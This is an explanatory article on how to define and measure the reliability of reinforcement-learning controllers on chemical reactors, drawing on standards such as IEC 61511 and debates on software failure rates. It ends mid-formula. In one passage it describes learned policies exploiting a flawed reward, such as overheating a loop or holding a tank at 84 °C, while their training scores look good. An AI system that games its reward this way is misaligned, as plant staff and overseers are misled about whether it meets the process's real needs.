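# Reliability of reinforcement-learning controllers in process plants: what it means and how it is measured

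## How a plant is controlled, and what a learned controller replaces

A process plant, such as a chemical works, refinery or paper mill, turns raw materials into products by holding temperatures, pressures, flows and levels close to chosen values, usually around the clock. Large cooling systems run on the same principles. A controller, now nearly always a program, does most of this work automatically. It reads the instruments and adjusts valves, pumps and heaters. Engineers have traditionally written the rule by which the program chooses these adjustments. A learned controller gets its rule from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that produces the rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. How far anyone can rely on a learned controller depends on both its rule and its position in the plant's automation, because in some positions a good deal of older and better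 understood equipment stands between a bad decision and an accident.

### The feedback loop

One example of a controlled process is a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat. Reactants flow in, product flows out, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel. The operators want the contents at 80 °C. A thermometer measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with this target, called the setpoint, and adjusts the cooling-water valve. The new water flow changes the temperature, which the thermometer measures again, forming a feedback loop.

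Reactors of this kind can be hard to bring back under control once they overheat. According to a European Commission bulletin (2016) that draws on 90 accidents with runaway reactions, the danger arises because heat removal grows linearly with temperature while heat production grows exponentially. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction doubles its speed with every 10 °C. If the contents warm from 80 to 90 °C with the jacket at 60 °C, heat production therefore doubles, but the temperature difference that drives the cooling grows only by half, from 20 to 30 degrees. Past some point the existing cooling cannot catch up. The bulletin lists cooling failure as the most frequent cause of runaway. Shutting off the feed may not be enough to stop a runaway, because unreacted material already in the vessel goes on reacting.

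Most loops in the chemical industry use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give its rule in a form that comes to this:

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the valve opening, u₀ is the opening that holds the reactor steady under normal conditions, and e is the error, the measured temperature minus the setpoint. Suppose u₀ is 40% and the reactor has been at 82 °C, 2 °C above its setpoint, for ten minutes. If Kp is 5 percentage points per degree, the proportional term opens the valve by another 10 points. The integral term grows for as long as the error lasts, and with Ki at 0.2 points per degree per minute it has added 4 points. The derivative term depends on how fast the temperature is changing, so it adds nothing while the temperature is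 steady. Many plants leave it out. The whole rule is short enough to write on a card, and its three constants, called gains, are the controller's tuning.

Loops can also nest. In cascade control, which is common on reactors, an outer loop measures the reactor temperature and sets the target for a faster inner loop that controls the jacket temperature.

PID theory assumes that the process responds roughly in proportion to valve movement, which holds near a steady operating point but fails far from it. The PID formula also has no term for a limit such as "never above 90 °C". Model predictive control (MPC) deals with both problems. At each step, an MPC controller uses a mathematical model to simulate the process over a period ahead and searches for the sequence of valve moves that best meets the control objective without crossing any stated limit. It applies only the first move, then repeats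 the search at the next step with fresh measurements. Errors in the model degrade the control, and a very detailed model can make the search too slow to finish in time. The model also has to be updated as the plant changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020) puts the time to re-identify a model at two weeks or more.

### The layers around the loop

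The ordinary loops make up the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the process at its operating targets. MPC, where a plant has it, usually sits one level above the PID loops and sends them setpoints. A slower optimiser above MPC may choose the most profitable steady operating point. Operators oversee all this from a control room, and alarms alert them to readings outside the normal band, ideally early enough for them to correct the problem.

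If the temperature passes a safe limit anyway, the safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over. It uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state, for example by stopping the feed and flooding the jacket with cold water. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. Related protections called interlocks block actions by an operator or a controller that could start a hazard. If the pressure still climbs too high, relief valves and bursting discs vent the vessel. In one accident described in the European Commission's bulletin, operators charged a vessel with 30 tonnes of a reactive monomer instead of the 20 in the recipe. The safety valve was too small for the runaway reaction that followed, the vessel burst, and three people died.

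HSE, Britain's regulator for workplace safety, asks in its guidance that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system. Where the two share a component, a power supply, a wiring route or a maintenance procedure, the plant must show how it achieves that independence. Independence matters because a single fault that both upsets the process and disables the trip would defeat two layers of protection.

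The quality of the BPCS affects safety even when there is a sound SIS behind it. HSE points out that failures of an ordinary control system can force the safety system to act more often, and each time it has to act, it could fail. A learned controller in the BPCS can therefore make a plant more dangerous even if the SIS is unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning in plant terms

The main terms of reinforcement learning can be explained using the reactor. The state is the information the controller has at a given moment, which includes the temperature, flows, current valve position and perhaps the last few readings. The action is the valve opening for the next minute. After each action the process moves to a new state, partly by chance. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a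 reactor in which a high coolant flow lowers the temperature one level nine times in ten, but a disturbance leaves it unchanged the tenth time. The reward is a number that scores each step. For example, it could be zero at exactly 80 °C and increasingly negative on either side, with a further deduction for wasted cooling water. The policy is the function that turns states into actions, usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers or more. An episode is one run of fixed length, scored as a unit. In a batch plant, one batch is a natural episode. In a continuous plant, the engineer picks a length, such as a day, which contains 1,440 decisions at one per minute.

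Training adjusts the policy, written π, so as to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and their sum over an episode is the return. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses, makes later rewards count for less. This choice matters in a slow process. With γ at 0.99 and one-minute steps, a reward an hour away has a weight of 0.55 and one eight hours away has a weight of 0.008, so training would barely penalize a policy that lets unreacted material build up through a shift. With γ at 0.999, the eight-hour weight is 0.62.

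The E stands for the expected value, an average over the episode's starting temperatures and concentrations, disturbances in feed and cooling water, any simulated instrument noise, and any randomness in the policy itself, each weighted by how often it occurs in training. The formula contains no limits. Bloor and colleagues add them as a separate requirement that the process stay inside its permitted region at each step with at least a stated probability. Methods for training under such constraints exist, but Brandner and Lucia observe that in practice most work turns the limit into a penalty in the reward. A policy may then violate the limit if the gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

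Nian, Liu and Huang (2020), in *A review On reinforcement learning*, estimate that learning even a nearly optimal policy by trial and error may take hundreds of thousands of steps for a complex process. At one step a minute, 300,000 steps are about seven months of operation, and for a fair part of that time the controller would not yet have learned to cool the reactor. Nobody would run a plant that way, so training takes place in a simulator, and the result depends heavily on how closely the simulator matches the plant.

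Once in service, the policy can be frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change, or it can keep learning. Some controllers combine the two. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a bioprocess controller whose designers trained it offline for three hours, froze part of the network, and let the last layers adapt to real-time data. Continued learning matters for reliability because it changes the controller, so earlier tests may no longer describe how it behaves. Those tests still describe a frozen policy without built-in randomness, which always gives the same valve position for the same inputs.

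### Why engineers want it, and why most of it stays in simulation

The main attraction of a learned controller is that most of the computing is done before it runs. MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a trained policy only evaluates a function, which took two thousandths of a second in the bioprocess case. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, add that the MPC problem often becomes too large to solve in the time available once it must account for uncertainty, whereas reinforcement learning accounts for uncertainty during training. They also note that reinforcement learning can work with a full model, a partial one or none. Spielberg and colleagues hoped for a controller that would keep adapting by itself and so avoid those weeks of re-identification.

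It is less clear how much of this improves control. Devarakonda and colleagues cite a simulated reactor with a decaying catalyst, on which learned tuning of the PID gains cut both the mean and the spread of a standard tracking-error score by more than 90% compared with conventional tuning. They also cite a comparison on three simulated processes, in which MPC with models fitted to data needed less data and gave less variable costs, while reinforcement learning coped better with complicated dynamics. Nian and colleagues point out that a policy trained in a simulator should not outperform an MPC controller built on the same simulator model if the MPC finds the true optimum. The MPC very probably can find it for one small reactor with a minute between decisions. The case for learning is stronger where the optimisation is too big or too slow, or where nobody has a usable model.

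Lawrence and colleagues rate constraint handling as straightforward in MPC and immature in reinforcement learning, especially for limits on process variables such as temperature. They found few implementations of reinforcement learning on physical systems, and those mostly dealt with PID tuning or a handful of variables, typically on cascaded laboratory tanks. The likely reasons they give include the extra engineering and software work, the amount of data needed, the lack of assurance that the closed loop will be stable, and results that vary considerably between implementations of the same algorithm.

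Bloor and colleagues, writing almost two years later, still saw "a persistent gap" between simulation studies and industrial deployment, and suggested that the amount of data reinforcement learning needs was perhaps to blame. That may be only part of the reason. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on an actual deployment and traces many of the difficulties to how engineers formulate the problem: instruments that do not show the full state, delayed rewards, the weighting of one goal against another, and reliance on simulated dynamics. More data would not settle, for example, how to weigh a degree of overshoot against the cost of cooling water. A few learned controllers do run in live plants, but most of the literature reports simulations.

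### Three places for a learned controller

In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of treating reinforcement learning as PID's successor. They distinguish the positions it can occupy in a plant's control system, each of which requires different authority, information and safeguards, and argue that the choice of position needs to be justified. They write about heating and ventilation, where a mistake usually reduces comfort or wastes energy, but the same positions apply to chemical plants.

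A policy that moves the valve directly replaces the PID controller, so its errors reach the process at once, and nothing else corrects them automatically before the trip acts. A neural network may respond sensibly at 79 and 81 °C but oddly at 86 °C if training rarely covered that temperature. Engineers can't predict this from the network's weights the way they can predict a PID controller's response from its gains. Bloor and colleagues see a case for learning such policies from process data when a system is poorly understood, but those are also the systems for which a trustworthy simulator is hardest to build.

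If the policy moves the setpoints of PID loops instead, the loops still reject small disturbances and the policy chooses only the operating point. Bloor and colleagues consider this the natural place for the policy in well-characterised processes. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) describes a related approach, tested on a simulated industrial problem, in which reinforcement learning finds good operating parameters and a tuned PID controller applies them. The policy can still choose the wrong setpoint, and if it is ten degrees too high, a good PID loop will accurately bring the reactor to that temperature. The policy can also change setpoints faster than the loop can follow, or set a temperature that cannot be reached even with the valve fully open, at which point the loop can make no further correction.

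A policy that tunes PID parameters keeps the PID formula and changes only its gains. This looks like the mildest intervention, and it has the best laboratory record. Devarakonda and colleagues report that, on a tank system, a learned tuner gave better control than a commercial auto-tuner, though it trained for 30 to 50 minutes and the commercial product took about ten. But gains determine whether a loop is stable. If they are too high, the temperature swings ever more widely, and if they are too low, the cooling responds late. Either fault can go unnoticed until the next disturbance. Designers therefore confine the gains to fixed intervals or restore the old values when tracking gets worse. Tuning can also be combined with other uses of a learned policy. For a simulated polymerisation reactor, Brandner and Lucia keep the sequence of steps in an expert's batch recipe and have one policy choose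 both the PID parameters and the numbers in the recipe, such as the values to hold.

The stirred tank from the beginning is the running example, with the learned controller in the most exposed of these positions. A frozen policy sets the cooling valve once a minute, or about 525,600 times in a year of uninterrupted running. A standby PID loop can take over the valve if an operator or an automatic check rejects the policy. An independent trip, with its own thermometer and valves, stops the feed and applies emergency cooling at 95 °C, and a relief device protects the vessel if that is not enough. Switching to PID can correct a bad decision by the policy but not a stuck valve, because the policy and the PID loop use the same thermometer and valve.

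## What counts as a failure of a controller

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical and control equipment, defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" in its online vocabulary (Electropedia, *reliability*, 2015). A reliability figure is meaningless unless the requirement, the time interval and the conditions are all specified.

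A supplier might describe the learned controller on the stirred tank as 99.9% reliable. If the figure refers to single decisions, the buyer should expect about 525 bad valve positions a year. If it refers to days without a failure, the buyer should expect a failure about every two years and nine months. If it refers to whole years, about one such controller in a thousand fails in any given year. The meaning of the figure depends just as much on the requirement. The same policy may keep the tank below 90 °C all year and still let it leave the band between 78 and 82 °C every week. Operating conditions also matter, since a policy that works well with cooling water at 12 °C may work poorly in August, when the water arrives at 24 °C.

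Researchers in reinforcement learning sometimes define reliability differently from engineers. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a policy to switch the heaters in a simulated submarine cooling loop. They call a controller reliable if it always drives the system towards its goal in a repeatable and specified manner, and they list robustness to disturbances and to changes in the system as a separate property. An engineer would include the disturbances in the given conditions. If the controller's job includes handling changes of feed, one that fails when the feed changes is unreliable, even if it behaves repeatably the rest of the time. An engineer would also replace "always", which no real controller achieves, with a probability.

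### Rates, repair times and demands

Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* supplies that probability. R(t) is the chance that an item performs as required from time 0 to time t, usually on the assumption that it works at the start. If failures come at a constant rate of λ per hour, then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

With λ at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the reactor's controller has a 99.8% chance of running for a day without failing and a 42% chance of running for a year. The mean time between failures is 1/λ, here 10,000 hours, but the chance of running that long without a failure is only exp(−1), or 37%. These figures hold only if the chance of failing in the next hour stays the same however long the controller has run. A frozen policy fits this assumption in one respect, because it does not wear out. But the conditions around it change with the seasons and with the dirt on the cooling surfaces, so its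 failure rate may change as well.

Availability is the share of time in which the item works:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

A controller can be available but unreliable. One whose program crashes every ten hours on average and restarts in 36 seconds has an availability of 99.9%, the same as one that fails once in 10,000 hours and needs ten hours of repair. But its chance of running for a day without a failure is 9%, compared with 99.8% for the other controller. Whether the crashes matter depends on what the valve does during those 36 seconds and how fast the reactor can heat up.

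The trip at 95 °C sits idle nearly all year, so the useful measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose hidden faults disable the trip at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a technician tests it once a year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the PFD is about 10⁻⁶ × 4,380, or 0.0044, which means the trip fails on about one demand in 230. HSE uses PFD for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously. The learned controller acts every minute, so a rate suits it. Multiplying the rate at which the controller triggers the trip by the trip's PFD gives the rate at which both fail. If the controller drives the tank to 95 °C twice a year, the trip will fail to stop it about once in 114 years, leaving only the relief device.

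Requirements in other industries take all three forms. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites a PFD of 10⁻³ for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control, and a limit of three seconds of downtime a year for an American air traffic control system. That limit is equivalent to an availability of 99.99999%, and would allow either one three-second outage or thirty outages of a tenth of a second each.

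The corresponding term for a safety system is safety integrity, the average probability that the system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period. Standards divide it into four levels. HSE treats it as a combination of availability (readiness to act) and performance (taking the right action in time). For example, a trip that is available all year may still act too late if its valve takes three minutes to close.

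None of these measures can make up for a bad requirement. If the only requirement on the reactor is to stay below 90 °C, a policy can meet it with perfect reliability by running the tank at 65 °C. The reaction is slow at that temperature, so unreacted feed builds up, and if the tank then warms, it can all react at once. Wilson and Black (1997), in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, describe a real accident of this type. Programmers had set a batch reactor's computer to respond to any fault by leaving all controlled variables as they were and sounding an alarm. The computer also had to increase the cooling-water flow to a condenser just after catalyst was added. One day a fault arose immediately after the catalyst went in. The computer left the flow unchanged, as specified, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents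 into the open air through the relief valve.

A controller can also be safe but useless. If an automatic check switches the valve to the standby PID loop at every unfamiliar reading, the policy will cause no accidents, mainly because it rarely controls the valve. A response that is safe for one piece of equipment also may not be safe for everything that depends on it. Montana and colleagues give the example of a submarine that loses a coolant pump. Shutting down the reactor is safe for the reactor but creates new safety problems for the vessel, so they wanted a policy that could keep the reactor running at reduced power.

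### Random and systematic, dangerous and safe

The 2003 first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, defines a failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function, and a fault as an abnormal condition that may lead to a failure. Some requirements describe behaviour to avoid, and that behaviour then counts as a failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the first edition, and IEC (2016) has since issued a second.

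Random hardware failures come from degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but equipment with many components fails at a predictable rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a specific cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Repair without such a change usually does not prevent the failure from recurring, and an engineer can reproduce the failure by recreating its cause.

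The standard's distinction between dangerous and safe failures concerns the safety system. A dangerous failure could leave that system in a hazardous state or unable to act, while a safe failure could not, the usual example being a trip that shuts the plant down for no reason. An ordinary controller needs a slightly different test. Its failure is dangerous if it could lead to harm unless another layer of protection acts. The two distinctions are independent of each other, as these examples from the reactor show:

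| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The cooling valve corrodes and sticks almost shut | The policy's computer loses power and the PID loop takes over |
| Systematic | The policy closes the valve whenever warm cooling water coincides with concentrated feed | The policy produces an invalid number whenever a flow reading is zero, and the PID loop takes over |

If a frozen policy closes a valve at the wrong moment, it will do so again whenever it receives the same readings, and maintenance will not prevent this. Its bad actions are therefore systematic failures. Correcting one requires changing the policy, in practice by retraining it, which can also change its response to many other inputs.

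The definition of systematic failure fits a policy with built-in randomness less neatly. The network of Montana and colleagues produces a probability for each combination of heaters, and the controller can either take the most probable combination or draw one at random. When it drew at random in their simulation, the number of heaters in use never settled. Given the same readings each time, such a policy might choose a dangerous action one time in fifty. The first edition of IEC 61511 requires a deterministic link between cause and failure, as does the wording of its parent standard, IEC 61508, in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), and here the link is not strictly deterministic. But the fault still lies in the design, and only a new design removes it, so it makes sense to call the failure systematic.

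### Can software have a failure rate?

According to a note in the first edition of IEC 61511, engineers cannot put a statistical figure on systematic failures, because it is hard to foresee what will trigger them. If that is right, any failure rate for a learned policy is meaningless under this classification. Yet the same standard defines safety integrity as a probability, and the definition covers failures from every cause, including systematic ones.

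Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a longtime member of the American committee for the standard, defends it on practical grounds. In a Kenexis podcast, he argues that putting numbers on systematic failures does little to make a system safe. He fears that engineers will do a calculation, like the answer and stop looking for the faults. The standard therefore deals with systematic failures through verification, validation and audits. This is a reason not to rely on a failure rate, but it does not show that there is no rate to measure.

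Littlewood argues that software has a failure rate even though its faults are systematic. A systematic fault causes a failure once the triggering input arrives, but when that input arrives depends on the world outside the program and is uncertain. Operators therefore see software failures at unpredictable times, just as they do hardware failures, and the same measures apply to both. The rates of individual faults can differ widely, as in the data on large IBM systems that Littlewood reproduces. About a third of the faults were of a kind that would appear once in some 5,000 years of running, while the most active kind appeared about every 19 months. Littlewood adds that a program has a failure rate only in a particular environment, and that testing in one environment does not reveal the rate in another.

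The second edition of the standard is closer to this view. According to Kenexis, a note in that edition explains that a failure caused by a latent fault occurs once a particular set of circumstances arises. Thomas, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, goes further in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*. Thomas points out that some design errors defeat a safety function every time, such as a valve actuator too weak to close against the pressure. Others, such as poor frost protection, only make failures more frequent, and these failures occur at random. Thomas wants engineers to include these random failures in their calculations as well as try to eliminate them. Thomas also says that manufacturers' certificates often leave out systematic failures and show failure rates ten times lower than users find in the field.

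Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the usual statistical model, in which every run of a program has the same chance of success, for most software. One counterexample is a program whose counter overflows on the 65,536th run. It succeeds 65,535 times, which looks like overwhelming evidence of reliability, and then is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before going wrong on 29 February 2020. They also deny that running a million copies for one hour is the same test as running one copy for a million hours. They accept that the model may hold for a simple interlock that has no memory.

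In reply, Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year test a textbook mistake, because tests of a date-dependent program must sample the dates on which it will run. They accept that the simple model does not always fit, and point to more general ones for those cases. They also agree that nobody can demonstrate a rate like 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters service, but the Sizewell B requirement of 10⁻³ per demand was modest enough for statistical testing to confirm it with high confidence. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, adds that the counterexamples lack a definition of a single trial. A trial needs a known starting state, a definite outcome and a chance of success that does not depend on earlier trials. The program with the overflowing counter cannot meet these conditions,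 though a program that clears its memory before each run can.

A learned policy whose network is frozen and sees only current readings has no counter to overflow, so it resembles the interlock that Daniels and Tudor exempt. However, the reactor's state carries over from one decision to the next. A bad decision at 10:00 leaves the tank hotter at 10:01, when the policy has to decide again, so the 525,600 decisions in a year amount to far fewer independent trials. Simulated episodes can be independent if the simulator draws the starting state and the disturbances afresh each time and clears any memory in the policy. Successive days in a continuous plant are not independent, because each day starts with the tank as the previous day left it. The objection about a million copies also applies in part, because a thousand simulated days that each start with a clean cooling jacket will not reveal a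 fault that appears only after three weeks of fouling.

Seasons cause the same problem as the leap year. Suppose the policy's only fault is the one in the table, and that warm water and concentrated feed coincide about twice a year, always in July or August. The failure rate averaged over the year is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. An engineer who tests from October to May will see 5,832 hours without a failure. The constant-rate formula gives such a run a probability of 26%, but for this policy it is certain. The policy still has a failure rate, but it is about 1.3 × 10⁻³ per hour in July and August and zero in the other months. The mistake is using a test under one set of conditions to support a claim about another.

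Unlike most programs, a controller helps determine its own later inputs through its actions. A policy that holds the tank close to 80 °C rarely encounters 86 °C, so a fault at 86 °C seldom matters. Retraining may leave that fault in place but let the temperature vary more, so that the fault starts to cause failures. For the same reason, replaying old readings from the years of PID control is a poor test of a new policy, since they record only the situations that arose under the PID loop.

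For a frozen policy, then, the case for assigning a failure rate is stronger than the case against it. The rate applies to the policy in a particular plant and operating domain, and a change to any of these calls for a new estimate. Hardware has failure rates even though the timing of its failures is unpredictable, so the unpredictability of triggering events, which the standard's note gives as a reason against quantifying, does not rule out a rate for a policy. An engineer can look up the failure rate of a common valve because thousands of similar valves have a record, but a newly trained policy has no such record to draw on. Nobody can determine its failure rate from its weights either, so the evidence has to come from running it.

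### Four awkward cases

Counting failures requires a rule for borderline events. For example, a temperature might rise above the 90 °C limit for ten seconds and come back. If the tank heats at 1 °C a minute, it gains less than 0.2 °C in that time, which is within the error of many thermometers, so counting every such crossing would include a good deal of instrument noise. Physically, a crossing matters if the trip would no longer have had time to work. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* explains that the standard calls the time available "process safety time". It runs from the failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. It therefore starts before the temperature crosses any limit, and a ten-second violation may be the last part of a failure that began ten minutes earlier. A sensible rule allows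 short crossings of an operating limit but none of the trip limit. It also has to specify how often to take readings, because a ten-second excursion would show up in one-a-minute readings only one time in six.

A controller fails at its ordinary job when product misses its specification without creating a hazard, and the plant loses money. These failures belong in a separate count from demands on the trip, because hours of poor product and numbers of demands have different units and can't be meaningfully added. In a combined total, a sharp fall in hours of poor product could also hide a rise in demands on the trip.

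When an operator sees the temperature climbing and switches the policy off before a limit is crossed, the event counts as a failure of the policy, because the operator prevented the violation. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. If the policy heads for the trip limit ten times a year and operators catch nine of these events, the trip faces one demand a year, and a log of limit violations records only one of the policy's ten failures. Operators may also switch off a policy merely because its moves look strange to them. Replaying the event in the simulator from the moment of the takeover, with the policy left in charge, can help to distinguish these cases from real failures. If the replay is inconclusive, the cautious choice is to count a failure.

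The most troublesome case is a policy that does what its reward encourages. Montana and colleagues gave their policy one point per step for each heater that was on, up to eight, and deducted a constant whenever the temperature reached its limit. Suppose the loop can run only six heaters without overheating. With a deduction of 1, running all eight scores 7 points a step and running six scores 6, so the highest-scoring policy overheats the loop permanently. The deduction they actually used was large enough to make the reward negative above the limit, but it was the same for a tenth of a degree as for fifty degrees. Too high a penalty on cooling water use could similarly train the policy to hold the stirred tank at 84 °C.

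Such a policy has a high return, and nothing in the training record would look wrong. A definition of failure based on the reward would miss the problem, so the definition has to come from the needs of the process. Conventional software can also meet its requirements and still fail. Daniels and Tudor consider requirements the weak link in aviation, and cite an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. One contributing factor was a requirement, correctly implemented in the software, that allowed the spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main landing-gear struts carried weight.

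### A definition for the reactor

The following definition would work for the stirred tank. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real plant would set its own from its hazard analysis.

The operating domain covers feed rates from 70 to 100% of the design value, feed concentrations within 5% of the recipe, cooling water between 5 and 24 °C, and a control thermometer that reads within 0.5 °C of the true temperature. The plant separately records how long it spends outside this domain and what happens during that time. Otherwise, a supplier could improve the figures by defining the domain more narrowly.

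Inside the domain, and while the policy is setting the valve, any of these events is a dangerous failure:

- The temperature stays above 90 °C for more than 30 seconds, according to the trip's own thermometer, read once a second.
- The temperature reaches 95 °C, for however short a time.
- The temperature stays below 70 °C for more than ten minutes with the feed running, so that unreacted material can build up.
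- An operator or an automatic check takes the valve away from the policy, and a replay cannot rule out that one of the other events would have followed.

Repeated excursions count as one failure until the temperature has stayed between 78 and 82 °C for an hour. If the temperature is outside that range for more than 15 minutes without a dangerous failure, this is a performance failure and is counted separately. If a stuck valve causes any of these events, the plant records it as a hardware failure, but the trip must still respond.

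Operating time includes only the hours in which the policy sets the valve inside the domain. Suppose the policy does this for 6,000 hours in a year and has three dangerous failures, while the PID loop runs the tank for the other 2,760 hours. The policy's observed failure rate is 3/6,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Dividing by the whole year would understate this rate by including hours when the PID loop was in control. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in a one-day episode is 1 − exp(−24 × 5 × 10⁻⁴), or 1.2%. The observed hourly rate is fifty times the 10⁻⁵ per hour that HSE gives as the lowest rate that can be claimed for a control system not classed as safety-related.

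## Why good average performance does not show dependable operation

Engineers grade PID loops mostly on routine control, that is, on how closely a loop holds its setpoint and for how much of the time. Research on reinforcement learning usually reports the mean return, which also describes routine performance. A controller can do well on all of these measures and still fail too often, because a failure that happens once every year or two barely changes an average.

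### How plants grade an ordinary loop

The Harris index compares the variance of a controlled temperature, pressure or flow with the lowest variance that any feedback controller could achieve. That minimum is above zero because processes respond with a delay. Suppose a movement of the stirred tank's cooling valve first shows up in the thermometer reading four minutes later. Suppose also that disturbances shift the temperature every minute by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and that each shift persists until the controller corrects it. No feedback controller can correct the last four shifts in time, so the variance cannot fall below 4 × 0.1², or 0.04. If the temperature actually varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, its variance is 0.16, and

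Harris index = lowest achievable variance / actual variance = 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25

On this scale 1 is the best possible score. *Section 8 Control Loop Asset Monitor (CLAM)*, part of an ABB manual, uses the same direction. *A practical approach for large-scale controller performance assessment, diagnosis, and improvement* (Paulonis and Cox, 2002) describes Eastman Chemical's monitoring system, which uses a related index on which a value near 1 is bad, so a quoted figure means little without its definition. The calculation needs only routine operating data and the process delay (*Performance assessment of feedback controller output and process output*, 1997), and an engineer could apply it to a learned controller exactly as to a PID loop. The index suits a policy that holds a setpoint but not one that chooses setpoints for profit, which is why Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value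 of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, consider minimum variance almost irrelevant to MPC.

Plants also add up the absolute error over time. Chemical Processing's *How Does Your Control System Measure Up?* warns that setpoint changes and extra upsets distort this total, and that it is meaningless while a loop is in manual. The share of time in automatic mode shows whether operators let the controller run. Counting their interventions helps too, because an operator may leave a loop in automatic but keep changing its setpoint. Desborough and Miller report hundreds of interventions in a shift. Engineers can also count limit violations and alarms, but both counts depend on where the limits are set. Many plants have so many alarms that a real incident sets off a flood of them, and the operator cannot find the cause.

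A bad score does not always mean bad control. Paulonis and Cox describe a level loop on an Eastman reactor whose performance index worsened sharply when the process restarted after a shutdown. A second test began to indicate faulty hardware. But the mean error was only about 1% of the level range, which was good enough for that reactor.

Variance can lead an engineer to underestimate how often large deviations occur, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Non-Gaussian statistical measures of control performance* (Domański, 2017) reports a review of several hundred industrial loops in which only about 6% of the signals followed the normal distribution. Most had fat tails, meaning that values far from the average occurred much more often than a normal distribution predicts, and about 30% fitted a Cauchy distribution best. For example, suppose two tanks both spend half their time within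 0.67 °C of the 80 °C setpoint. If the temperature of the first follows a normal distribution and that of the second a Cauchy distribution, the first is above 85 °C for about nine seconds a year and the second for about 374 hours. An engineer who looked only at the middle of the two distributions would think the tanks identical. A real tank would not follow a Cauchy distribution very far from the setpoint, because there is only so much heat to release.

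### The baseline a learned controller has to beat

Around 2000, Honeywell graded 26,000 PID controllers from a wide range of continuous process industries, using a minimum-variance benchmark and a measure of oscillation. Desborough and Miller report that 16% were excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The other 36% were open loop, meaning that they were in manual or had their output stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the recorded data. Some were open loop for a good reason, such as controlling a bypass valve used only at start-up, but many were obsolete or operators could not run them in automatic. MPC did little better. As many as 30% of MPC controllers were out of use, and operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they had almost no effect.

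Older and newer figures are similar. Desborough and Miller cite two studies from 1993, by Ender and by Bialkowski, which also found only about a third of industrial controllers acceptable. The International Society of Automation (ISA) repeats Ender's figure of 30% of loops in manual mode, which drew on projects at hundreds of production sites. Domański quotes a 2013 review reporting that 60% of loops were badly tuned. Honeywell sold a loop-monitoring service, so it had an interest in finding problems, and its sample may not be typical. All these figures are more than a decade old, but they are still a reason to be cautious about any claim that a learned controller improved on the loop it replaced, because the old loop may have been badly tuned.

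At BP's Grangemouth refinery, for example, an oscillating temperature in a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, prevented a feed optimiser from running safely. An assessment found that four important PID controllers were badly tuned. Engineers retuned them, updated a few models and changed some temperature constraints, after which the optimiser could run and throughput rose. If a learned controller had been installed during the same overhaul, it might well have been credited with the improvement. A fair comparison therefore needs a freshly tuned PID loop and a valve that works properly. Eastman's engineers found that the most common problem was oscillation caused by valves that stuck or responded with slack, and a learned controller would have to work through the same valve.

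If a reinforcement-learning controller beat a well-tuned loop on the Harris index, that would show only better routine control. Honeywell graded each loop on 5,000 samples, spaced according to how fast the process responds. If the stirred tank responds over ten minutes, those samples cover 35 days and would probably not include a fault that appears twice a year.

### What the mean return hides

Suppose a plant tries two learned controllers on the stirred tank and scores each day of operation. Controller A scores 100 every day. Controller B runs the reactor a little harder and scores 104, except on one day in 500, when it overheats the tank, the trip shuts everything down and the score is −1,000. B has the higher mean:

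(499 × 104 − 1,000) / 500 = 101.8

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at the bad days instead. It is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases, α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

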